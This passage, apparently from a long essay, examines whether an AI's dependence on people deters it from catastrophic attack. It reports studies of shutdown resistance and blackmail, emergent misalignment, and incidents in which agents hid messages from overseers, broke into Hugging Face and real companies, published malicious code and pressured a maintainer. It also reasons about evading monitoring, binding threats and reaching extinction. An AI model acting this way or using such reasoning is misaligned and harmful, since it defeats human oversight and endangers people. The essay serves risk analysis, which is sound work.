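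The AI might also get much of what it wants peacefully. An AI that helped engineers replace coal power stations would prevent a lot of warming without the risk of being caught in a failed attack. Waiting is more attractive when the AI can partly achieve its goal than when it must achieve it completely or not at all.

We also don't know whether training would produce a goal of this kind. The example assumes that somebody gives the AI a formula and the AI follows it literally. Developers mostly train language models with examples and rewards, so the models may pick up many ordinary human concerns along with any flawed goal.

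A short time limit also makes survival unimportant. Gallow gives the example of an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Nothing that happens after you get the milk matters to it, and taking over the world would only delay the delivery. The AI Impacts reply works well here, because a one-shot catastrophe is rarely a good way to meet a deadline. For example, releasing a disease that takes months to spread cannot help with a task due tonight.

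But a deadline also removes reasons for restraint, as Thompson warned about short-sighted AIs in general. Depending on people would not deter the AI from taking a dangerous shortcut that would help it finish on time.

An AI might even want to stop running. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) suggest building such AIs deliberately as a safety measure. If an AI of this kind gained control of its own off-button, it would press the button instead of gathering resources. Nate Soares and colleagues had raised the problem that such an AI would have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson think this is not so serious.

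Dependence on people does not deter an AI that wants to be off. If its developers refused to shut it down, a lasting blackout would turn it off instead. But it would normally have easier options, such as misbehaving in front of its developers until they gave up on it.

### AIs that want to survive and attack anyway

An AI with long-term goals could attack because it wrongly believes it can survive without people. In the calculation above, the AI needed a 40% chance of survival for an attack to be worthwhile. If it puts the chance at 60% when the true figure is zero, the attack seems to be worth 3%, so it goes ahead. An AI with worse prospects under human control would attack even if it were less confident of surviving.

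Retraining or replacement can make those prospects very bad. Suppose the developers plan to retrain the AI tomorrow, which cuts its chance of achieving the goal by waiting from 2% to 0.1%. The chance of survival it needs for an attack to be worthwhile then falls from 40% to 2%. An AI that cares about the distant future might take that chance, so the AI Impacts reply does not cover this case either. But if the AI is certain to die in the attack and has to be running to achieve its goal, the attack is still worth nothing to it.

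Philosophers disagree about whether an AI has to object to retraining. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent can change its goal without being irrational, because it should take the means to a goal only while it has that goal, and after the change it no longer has the old goal to fail at. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replied that AIs may well judge the future by their present values anyway, as people tend to, and that current AIs seem to do this a little.

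Gallow found a tendency towards keeping one's desires, but he pointed out that dying doesn't change them. This tendency therefore gives an AI no reason to prefer retraining to destruction.

Replacement can also help achieve the AI's goal. If an AI's goal is to cure a disease and its successor will search for a cure more competently, replacement makes a cure more likely. The AI's motive to attack is strongest when it expects its successor to have a different goal.

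The hardest case for AI Impacts is one in which an AI that needs people threatens to cause a catastrophe unless they keep it running. Once people have refused, carrying out the threat would gain the AI nothing and destroy its own supplies, so they may not believe the threat. To convince them, the AI would have to arrange in advance for the harm to follow automatically if they refused.

Suppose the AI has a 2% chance of survival if it makes no threat, and people would give in to a binding threat 60% of the time. Making the threat would raise its chance of survival from 2% to 60%, but would also create a 40% chance of a catastrophe that kills it and a great many people. Because it expects to be deleted anyway, it would be better off making the threat even if people would give in only 3% of the time. If it already had an 80% chance of survival, the same threat would lower that chance to 60%,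 so it would be better off not making it.

An AI that has long-term goals, knows that it depends on people and wants to live could still cause a catastrophe by making a threat it hopes never to carry out. Whatever it set up to carry out the threat could go off by mistake, even after people gave in. If the chance of this were 1% each month, the chance of it happening within five years would be about 45%.

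An AI would have good reasons not to threaten a catastrophe to win a concession. It would first need the ability to cause the catastrophe, and it would lose secrecy by announcing the threat, which would prompt people to look for a way to disarm it. A smaller threat might win the same concession with less danger to the AI.

### Do AI models resist shutdown?

In one experiment that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading AI models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models in the test, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

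The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when the researchers explained that it should comply even if this interrupted its work, and to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found that clearer instructions could remove the rest. The resistance disappeared when they told three leading models how to shut themselves down, which was to continue to the next task. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system was going to replace them. If the models had been protecting their own existence, being told of their permanent replacement should have made them resist more. However, Chin reports that Palisade Research, the safety group behind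 the maths experiment, saw more resistance when it told models that nobody would ever run them again. An AI whose main goal is to get a task done could react in both ways, since replacement gives the task to a more capable system and permanent shutdown might leave it undone.

Palisade has suggested another explanation, which does not require the models to want to survive. Developers often train models on maths and coding tasks that reward correct answers, so the models may learn to get round obstacles, including a shutdown script.

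Thorstad adds that neither complying with the script nor resisting it caused harm, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do if staying on led to a catastrophe. A request to shut down is a sign that something may be going badly wrong, and an AI that cares about the consequences should take notice. He also thinks most of the problem was with Grok 4, and that the other 12 models' behavior may be evidence against widespread resistance.

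In an earlier experiment in June 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave 16 models from several companies a task and access to a fictional company's emails. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down later that day and that he was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to Chin, telling the models not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

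The researchers had removed less harmful options and had not seen this behaviour in real use. Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real, so ordinary safety tests could miss some of the risk. Chin reports that further training, including on stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate in Anthropic's test from 65% to 19% by May 2026, and that newer Claude models score at or near zero. In later tests, Anthropic found other harmful behaviour, such as secretly tampering with code.

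This kind of blackmail is very different from a suicidal threat. Exposing the affair would not have cut off the model's electricity, so the model had nothing more to lose by going through with it. The experiment shows that some models would use a threat to achieve a goal in a contrived situation, but not that any of them would make a threat they would not survive carrying out.

None of these experiments gave a model a choice between its goal and its own survival, because in each one the model had to stay on to finish its task. A better test would let a model complete a harmless task only by ending its own run, without telling it whether to prefer finishing the task or staying on. If models readily ended their runs, their resistance to shutdown would look more like an effort to finish the task than an effort to survive. That would weaken the dependence argument, which assumes that an AI values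 its own future.

### Can training produce harmful aims by accident?

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model (gave a finished model extra training) on computer code with security flaws. It then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the rates as 20% of answers to eight questions and 6% across 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how often this happened, because the eight questions were selected.

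When Betley and colleagues presented almost identical flawed code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. So the model seems to have picked up the bad intent behind the original examples.

The effect can be larger with other models and data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty while it answered. This raised its honesty score above the original level, but 24.2% or 20.8% of its answers were still misaligned, depending on the method.

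Some of the harmful behaviour may have been latent in the models before the fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces it, in the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to a pattern of internal activity that was already there. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had never had the harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also found that a model could answer some questions badly and others normally.

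The percentages are hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the rate can change substantially when different judges score the same answers, or when researchers move the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. A single rate also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability, or show what kind of misalignment it is. The kind matters here because a model that gives reckless financial advice is very different from one that would destroy its own power supply to achieve a goal.

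These experiments also measured only what models wrote in response to questions. A model could write that it wanted to rule over people without ever planning or trying to. To carry out a one-shot attack, a model would have to keep the same aim through a long preparation.

The AI Impacts reply leaves out emergent misalignment as a possible source of danger. The fine-tuned models gave harmful answers even though their training contained no long-term goal, and in Qwen's case the cause looks more like a persona than a calculation about resources. A more capable AI that acted out a destructive persona in the same way might never calculate whether it could survive without people.

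## The case that killing everyone is too hard without follow-up

An AI willing to destroy itself may still be unable to kill everyone, because people live in so many places that a single attack might not reach them all. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon concluded in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, May 2025) that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for an AI to cause extinction, and that the AI would have to be able to carry on without people to do so.

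### How the study worked

In Scientific American, Vermeer explains that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought humans were too numerous, too widespread and too adaptable for an AI to wipe out. They then tried to prove themselves wrong by working out how an AI might use nuclear war, disease or climate change to kill everyone.

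They asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, so their conclusions apply equally whether or not the AI values its survival. They also considered only extinction, so an attack that killed seven billion people and ended industrial civilization would count as a failure.

The team preferred scenarios to probabilities because they doubted that forecasts of extinction, which often range from 0 to 10% by 2100, would help policymakers much. Estimates of the chance of "doom" are even harder to use. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use the word to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the chance at 10 to 20% but says that anyone who gives such a number is guessing.

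A scenario study is also limited by what the researchers can think of. Even people who fear extinction find it hard to describe how it would happen. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). That could be because extinction is hard to cause, or because people are bad at foreseeing how a much more capable AI would cause it.

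### Nuclear weapons

The team considered three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could give AI a part in nuclear decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain control of the weapons without authorization. According to the Los Angeles Times, the team thinks strict safeguards make this impossible "at present", but that it could become possible if AI enters the chain of decisions or breaks into the systems.

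Their finding about extinction would hold even if those safeguards failed. Suppose an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. Vermeer writes that the explosions could not hit everyone directly, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. Even if the AI targeted the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. Some people would probably survive the cold and hunger that followed.

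The comparison with the asteroid is only partly reassuring, since a smaller disaster could still kill everyone. But even an asteroid of that size might not kill everyone. A review of the research, *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), reports that some scholars expect a few human populations to survive such an impact.

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health is more worried about nuclear war than RAND is. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that the commission sees a low likelihood of nuclear war having "extinction potential" this century, and expects that such a war would cause famine in every region of the world. However, a famine could reach every region without killing everyone in any of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly, but would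 leave people much less able to deal with the next threat.

### Disease and the last 800,000 people

Vermeer's team considered disease a plausible extinction threat, but he uses the example of a disease that kills 99.99% of people to illustrate how difficult extinction would be. Of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, about 820,000 would survive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a disease would have to kill all but one person in every two million, or about 99.99995%.

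This calculation assumes that everyone catches the disease. If *N* is the world's population, *i* the share of people who catch the disease and *d* the share of those who die, the number of survivors is

*N*(1 − *i* × *d*)

A disease that kills 99.99% of the people it infects would leave about 820,000 survivors if everyone caught it. If one person in a thousand avoided infection, it would leave about nine million. Even if the disease killed everyone it infected, the 8.2 million people who avoided it would survive. So beyond a certain point, making the disease deadlier hardly reduces the number of survivors, and the species depends on some people never catching it.

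The team reached a similar conclusion. They thought an AI could probably achieve near-total lethality and could make the attack global, but that some communities would inevitably isolate themselves once they saw what was happening. The AI would then have to infect those communities or kill them in some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility", which is less reassuring than the study's overall conclusion.

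There is some historical evidence that disease alone rarely wipes out a species. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a study in which infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. After Europeans arrived in the Americas, epidemics killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population, but the rest survived. However, natural diseases are a poor guide to diseases deliberately made worse, and experts disagree widely about the risk those pose. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie think it extremely unlikely that an engineered disease would be the main cause of human extinction, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance at 1 in 30 this century.

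### The four capabilities

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- It must have the objective of causing extinction.
- It must control the physical systems that create the threat, such as factories or weapons.
- It must persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide what it is doing for long enough.
- It must be able to survive and operate without people to maintain it.

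Extinction is so hard to cause that an AI would have to aim for it. Vermeer writes that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, because the attacker would have to persist through one obstacle after another. An AI could start an epidemic as a side effect of some other plan, but it would then have no reason to look for the survivors. An AI could still aim for extinction as a means to another goal, as did the AI that wanted to minimize human-caused warming.

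The study connects to the dependence argument through the AI's need to survive without human maintainers. The team expected that after enough deaths in a pandemic, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". People would still be alive on remote islands, in mountain villages and wherever else they had kept the disease out, and killing everyone would require finding them.

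The AI might only need to run until it had reached the last survivors, and critics of the dependence argument think some power sources could work unattended for months. Suppose people survived in 10,000 separate places and the AI could reach 20 of them a day. It would need 500 days. If its power failed after six months, it would have reached a little over a third of those places. The survivors could also move, hide or cut the power to the nearest data centre.

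The AI would also need a way to act in those places, which the team thought would take either human helpers or robots capable of a wide range of work. A separate RAND paper warns that once robots are common, millions of them might be only "a software update away" from serving an AI-enabled adversary. An AI could then take over robots much faster than it could build them, but they would still need charging and repairs.

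An AI could try to arrange the follow-up before it stopped running, but any robots it left with instructions would run down too. Any human followers it recruited would have to keep killing long after it was gone, until everyone was dead, including themselves. Very few people want that, and even Aum Shinrikyo meant to spare its own members. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the group's membership at several thousand, enough people to revive the species by Vermeer's estimate.

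Combining several methods in one attack is more promising for the attacker, because no single method would have to kill nearly everybody. The team recognized that a capable adversary might do this. But an AI that expects to stop running has to choose all its methods beforehand. It can't wait to see who survives the first one, as an AI that persists could.

### What a one-shot attack could still do

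According to RAND, an AI that stops running soon after it attacks would almost certainly fail to cause extinction by disease or nuclear war. The same attack could easily cause a global catastrophe. One of the stricter definitions that ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions requires 10% of the world's population, about 820 million people, to die. An attack could kill that many without anyone going to remote islands afterwards to kill the survivors.

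Collapse also requires far fewer deaths than extinction. The astronomer Martin Rees has argued that cities would quickly become uninhabitable if a disaster cut off their power and food. Billions of people might survive and still be unable to keep modern industry going.

So RAND's finding suggests a limit on how bad a catastrophe is likely to be, but it doesn't refute the claim that an AI could cause one it does not survive. An AI whose goal requires extinction would also have little reason to launch an attack that it expects to leave 800,000 people alive, though this would not deter an AI that only wanted to stop modern industry.

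### The gases that warm the climate

The scenario that came closest to refuting the team's hypothesis was heating the planet with industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and remain in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. In the team's view, humanity could survive ordinary climate change by moving to cooler places, even to the poles. But Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases would make the whole planet too hot for people. The team calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they add that it is unclear what AI would contribute.

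No one would have to hunt for survivors in this scenario, because the heat would reach every refuge. The Sociable lists the scenario's minimum requirements as large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the objective of causing extinction. The list does not include survival without human maintainers, which is hard to reconcile with the team's general claim that an AI would need all four capabilities. People would be alive to maintain the AI during the years of production, and it would have finished that work by the time they died.

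Warming the planet with manufactured gas is still not a one-shot action, because the AI would have to do most of the work before the harm could continue without it. Gas does not multiply as a contagious disease does, so if somebody shut the AI down when it had made a tenth of the gas, the rest would never be made. The AI might stockpile the gas and release it all in a short time at the end, and the warming would then continue without the AI, but it would first have to direct and hide a vast industrial project.

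Vermeer points out that the amount of gas needed is less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year. But the plastics industry has factories all over the world and doesn't need to hide them. If the AI needed 300 million tonnes, production would take a century at three million tonnes a year, or ten years at 30 million. Faster production would be harder to conceal, while slower production would give people more time to notice the gas in the atmosphere.

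So dependence on people would not make this scenario impossible. The AI would need to persist for years while still relying on people, and its main problem would be getting caught.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's objections

The month after RAND published its report, the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) argued that the RAND team had no basis for their confidence, because they considered only three methods and gave no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to those. According to the Observatory, assuming such a limit means claiming to know the mind of something vastly smarter than the researchers.

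This objection applies fully to an AI that does not persist, since it too might discover a method nobody has thought of. A reader replied that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should start by naming another one. That seems fair, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. Any new method would still have to reach people everywhere without further help from the attacker. Harms that spread from person to person struggle to do so because people can isolate themselves, but a change to the whole planet's environment might not have that limit. The gas scenario shows that RAND's argument about scattered populations is weaker against environmental harms of this kind.

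The Observatory also objected that an AI need not kill many people to win. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. An AI that had taken control could cause extinction later.

This is a serious objection to RAND's conclusion about AI in general, but it barely applies to an AI that stops running. The Dutch surrendered to an army that could bomb another city and then occupy the country. If an AI killed 0.01% of the world's population and then stopped running, there would be nothing to surrender to, and the other 99.99% would carry on.

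A reader also accused the Observatory of changing the question, because RAND had deliberately studied ways of causing extinction, not ways of taking power. The Observatory replied that control makes killing everyone easier, since whoever has it can order one part of the population to kill another. That is true of an AI that persists, and it supports RAND's view that the attacker has to be there at the end.

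The Observatory thought the team was wrong to expect that spreading a disease would require capable robots, since an AI could hire or persuade people to do the work. An AI with money and an internet connection might therefore not need a body to launch the attack. The objection is weaker for the follow-up, because after society had collapsed there would be no banks to pay people through and little for them to buy.

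Finally, the Observatory objected to the comfort people might take from the study. The team considered two of the three nuclear routes serious risks, and the Observatory found it "hardly comforting" that a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. This criticism is about the harm, so it applies whether or not the AI persists.

Vermeer uses the study to argue against halting AI development, which he says would sacrifice large benefits to avoid a very uncertain extinction. But the risk to everyone else could still be large even if the last 800,000 people are hard to kill, and a case against halting would have to weigh that risk too. His other recommendations depend less on how likely extinction is. Fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful warming gases and better pandemic surveillance would make any attack less deadly, whether the attacker was an AI or a person.

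### Would the survivors recover?

To avoid extinction, survivors have to feed themselves and have children for generations. A few thousand people living together could well have better prospects of doing this than a much larger number scattered across the world. If a disease killed 99.99% of people everywhere it reached, a city of ten million would have about 1,000 survivors and a town of 20,000 would have two. Most of them would be alone and would have to find one another. An island of 5,000 people that had kept the disease out would still have its families, boats and farmers.

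People lived without electricity or industry for most of their history, which suggests that small groups can survive without them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated from the long survival of humans and their close relatives that natural events have less than a one in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the researcher Seth Baum's caution that this record does not account for the fragility of modern civilization. Many survivors today would have to learn quickly how to live without supermarkets, which early humans already knew how to do.

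RAND's report also describes "a high risk of extinction even with a viable surviving human population" because the survivors would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. This weakens the claim that extinction requires follow-up by the attacker, since a drought or another epidemic could kill the remaining people.

The risk that surviving groups later die out weakens the claim more if there are few groups or if the same disaster would hit them all. A group with a 1% chance of dying out each year has about a 63% chance of dying out within a century. If there were 20 such groups and their fates were independent, the chance that all of them would die out in that time would be only about 1 in 9,000. But years of cold after a nuclear war would threaten every group at once, and the chance of losing them all could then be much closer to 63%.

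Disasters do sometimes combine in this way. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs struck a world already under stress from enormous volcanic eruptions. He expects some catastrophes today to set off others, but he thinks human extinction would be very hard to cause, even for several threats together.

Rebuilding civilization is a separate question from staying alive. Researchers including Maher and Baum, the philosopher William MacAskill and Haydn Belfield have studied how a collapse might lead to recovery or extinction. No past collapse is comparable. The American epidemics came closest in the share of people they killed, but colonists were taking the survivors' land at the same time, so we can learn little from the epidemics about how well people would rebuild if left alone.

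Survivors of a catastrophe today would inherit tools, books, seeds and plenty of already refined metal, but would have lost most of the specialists who knew how to use them. Chip factories depend on tacit knowledge that would be hard for either an AI or the surviving people to recover, though people could farm and build towns again without it.

If the survivors never rebuilt, the attack would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, which covers the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. An AI could cause that loss without killing everyone, and RAND's team did not study it.

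## How much an AI must do before the act

An AI that doesn't need to survive its attack still has to keep running on other people's computers until the attack begins. So even if this dependence doesn't deter the AI, it gives people a chance to prevent the attack.

That chance depends on how much the AI has to do. An AI that only had to misuse something people had already built would be exposed for less time than one that had to make something new.

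### What preparation can require

A longer plan is riskier for the AI because developers keep logs, retrain their models and retire old ones. If there is a 5% chance each month that somebody discovers the plan, it has a 54% chance of staying secret for a year and a 29% chance of staying secret for two. The AI could pass its plans to other copies so that no single copy had to run for long, but an investigator might find what it wrote down for those copies.

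An AI would also need money to get equipment or paid help. It might earn some through legitimate work, but somebody would have to provide an account, and the payments would leave a record. Banks already look for unusual payments for reasons unrelated to AI.

Physical work exposes the plan to people who aren't watching computers, such as suppliers who take orders, couriers who deliver them, and neighbours who see who comes and goes. Some attacks might also need laboratory trials, which can fail in ways that attract attention.

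The AI could get people to do this work. A helper who knows the purpose may refuse or call the police, so the AI would probably split the work into jobs that look harmless. Even then, a helper might wonder what the job is for and report it. If the AI needs 20 helpers and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting something odd, the chance that none of them does is about 36%.

An AI with a trusted job could avoid some of these risks. If a company already lets it order supplies and direct robots in a warehouse, one more order looks routine. Preparation will become easier to hide as companies give AI systems more authority.

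### Ten steps that nobody notices

Suppose an attack has ten necessary steps, and people will stop it if they notice any of them. If each step has a chance *p* of passing unnoticed and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them pass is

*p*<sup>10</sup>

The AI gets through about 35% of the time when *p* is 90%, but only about 3% when *p* is 70%. Ordinary vigilance can therefore protect well against a long plan, even if people miss most of the individual steps. It protects less well against a short one, since an attack with five steps at 70% each would get through about 17% of the time.

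But the steps are unlikely to be independent. If one monitoring system watches all ten and the AI has learned what that system misses, the AI is more likely to get the later steps past it once the first has succeeded. Suppose half of all companies monitor their AI systems badly, so that each step has a 95% chance of going undetected, and half monitor them well, so that each has a 45% chance. The average is still 70%, but at a company picked at random the AI has about a 30% chance of completing all ten steps undetected, rather than the 3% it would have if the steps were independent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the badly monitored companies. In the extreme case, where one blind spot covers all ten steps, the AI is as likely to hide all ten as to hide one.

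People also have to act on what they notice. If they notice 30% of the steps but respond to only half of those, each step has an 85% chance of passing and the whole plan succeeds about 20% of the time.

Repeated attempts help the AI too. Ten independent attempts, each with a 3% chance of success, would give it about a 25% chance of succeeding at least once. But the attempts are independent only if people learn nothing from catching one. A good investigation of the first failure should make the next attempt harder, which is a reason to take small incidents seriously.

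### How long a task can AI complete?

An AI also has to be competent enough to carry out the steps. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, measures this with the 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts take on software tasks that a model is expected to complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and reports that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

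The time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the AI can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents (models connected to tools that let them act over many steps) are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. So if an AI did preparation that would take a person a month, people might have much less than a month to notice it.

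METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It added this warning in May 2026, on the same day as its result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR calculates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures, which works best when many of the tasks are difficult for the model. Few of the tasks are difficult for a very capable model, so its horizon depends more on the shape of the curve than on the model's results.

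The older figures look more solid. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, the results generally fell within the earlier estimates' margins of error.

Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon would need six more doublings to reach that, which would take three and a half years at the old rate. It would then complete such a task half the time, which is not very reliable for an attacker that might get only one try. If each of ten steps had a 50% chance of success, the whole plan would work about once in 1,000 attempts.

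The AI could retry a step that fails without drawing attention, but retrying doesn't always help. METR found that on tasks about as long as GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A single step that the AI always fails would be enough to stop the plan.

METR's tasks are also tidier than an attack would be. They come with clear instructions and answers a computer can mark, and most are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The time horizons are therefore weak evidence of whether an AI could manage suppliers or keep a nervous accomplice calm.

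### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. The company had turned off some safeguards to see how much the models could do. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Agents that couldn't solve them looked for ways to cheat, began leaving messages for one another and got onto the internet.

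Investigators from METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents broke into some of its production systems between 11 and 13 July.

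People had several chances to notice. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and investigators traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal service, investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were leaving one another messages again.

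These signs pointed to the behaviour that made the July attack possible, though they did not all belong to a single plan, since the agents in May were doing unrelated work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not realize how important the messages were. It did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

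The attack also suggests that plans involving many copies of an AI may leak less than human conspiracies. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, METR found that over 90% joined in. Many recognized that it was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but very few held back. Across about 1,300 transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a person and none did, whereas among 700 human conspirators somebody would probably have told an outsider.

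No single agent had to last long. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newer one with the same task and a much larger budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. Some agents agreed to experiments likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the rest. This is some evidence that agents don't always put their own survival first, although many of these agents thought they had already failed and had little to lose.

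The attack's main coordinators stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs, and activity fell sharply. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day, and the attack did not continue without them.

Some agents left behind scripts that sent information to the message board after the agents had stopped. On 19 July, agents using a different model found material from the earlier runs and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. An AI's preparations could therefore survive its shutdown and save its successor much of the work, unless investigators find and remove them.

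OpenAI concluded that a company needs several independent controls, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. In the ten-step example, such controls would bring the chance of success back down from 30% towards 3%.

### A package that ran on 15 systems

The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organizations. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet.

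The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July. The two organizations it managed to reach hadn't noticed them either. An AI can evidently do unauthorized things for about three months before anyone notices, even if it isn't trying very hard to hide.

In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry that programmers download from. The package ran on 15 real systems in the roughly one hour before the registry's security systems removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company that Claude didn't know existed. The package sent back the company's login details, and Claude used them to get further into its systems.

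This resembles a one-shot action in one respect, because the package reached machines Claude had not chosen. But Claude was still active while the package was spreading. It saw automated scanners installing the package and took them for part of the simulation. Anthropic does not report whether any of the code kept running after Claude stopped, so we can't tell from this incident whether the harm outlasted the agent. Anthropic also does not describe the package copying itself from one machine to another. New machines ran it because they downloaded it from the registry, so removing it from there stopped further downloads.

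The same run shows how a small practical obstacle can delay an AI. Claude tried several ways to get money to pay for a phone number, and all of them failed. It eventually found a way to proceed without one. If an attack required a building full of equipment, there would probably be no free alternative to that equipment.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that they were real in all four of its runs and continued anyway. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped when it realized that it had broken into a real company. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because the model that stopped was the newest of the three, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

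Mythos 5's mistake raises a concern about the dependence argument. An AI that believes it is in a simulation has no reason to fear destroying the power stations it runs on, because it thinks they aren't real. It could understand that it needs people and still start something that kills them.

### Getting people to help

An AI would need human help, willing or not, for most preparation in the physical world. The best evidence that AI agents might seek such help comes from the *Incident Report* of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to the report, agents in one of AISI's cybersecurity tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

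Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. AISI recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had not anticipated behaviour this severe, although looking for dangerous behaviour is part of its job.

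Agents tried to add malicious code to an open-source project whose maintainer had to approve any changes. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, reports that they created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer. The agents could not get this one person's approval, and that was enough to keep the code out. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which describes the attempts as unsuccessful and mentions no known real-world harm.

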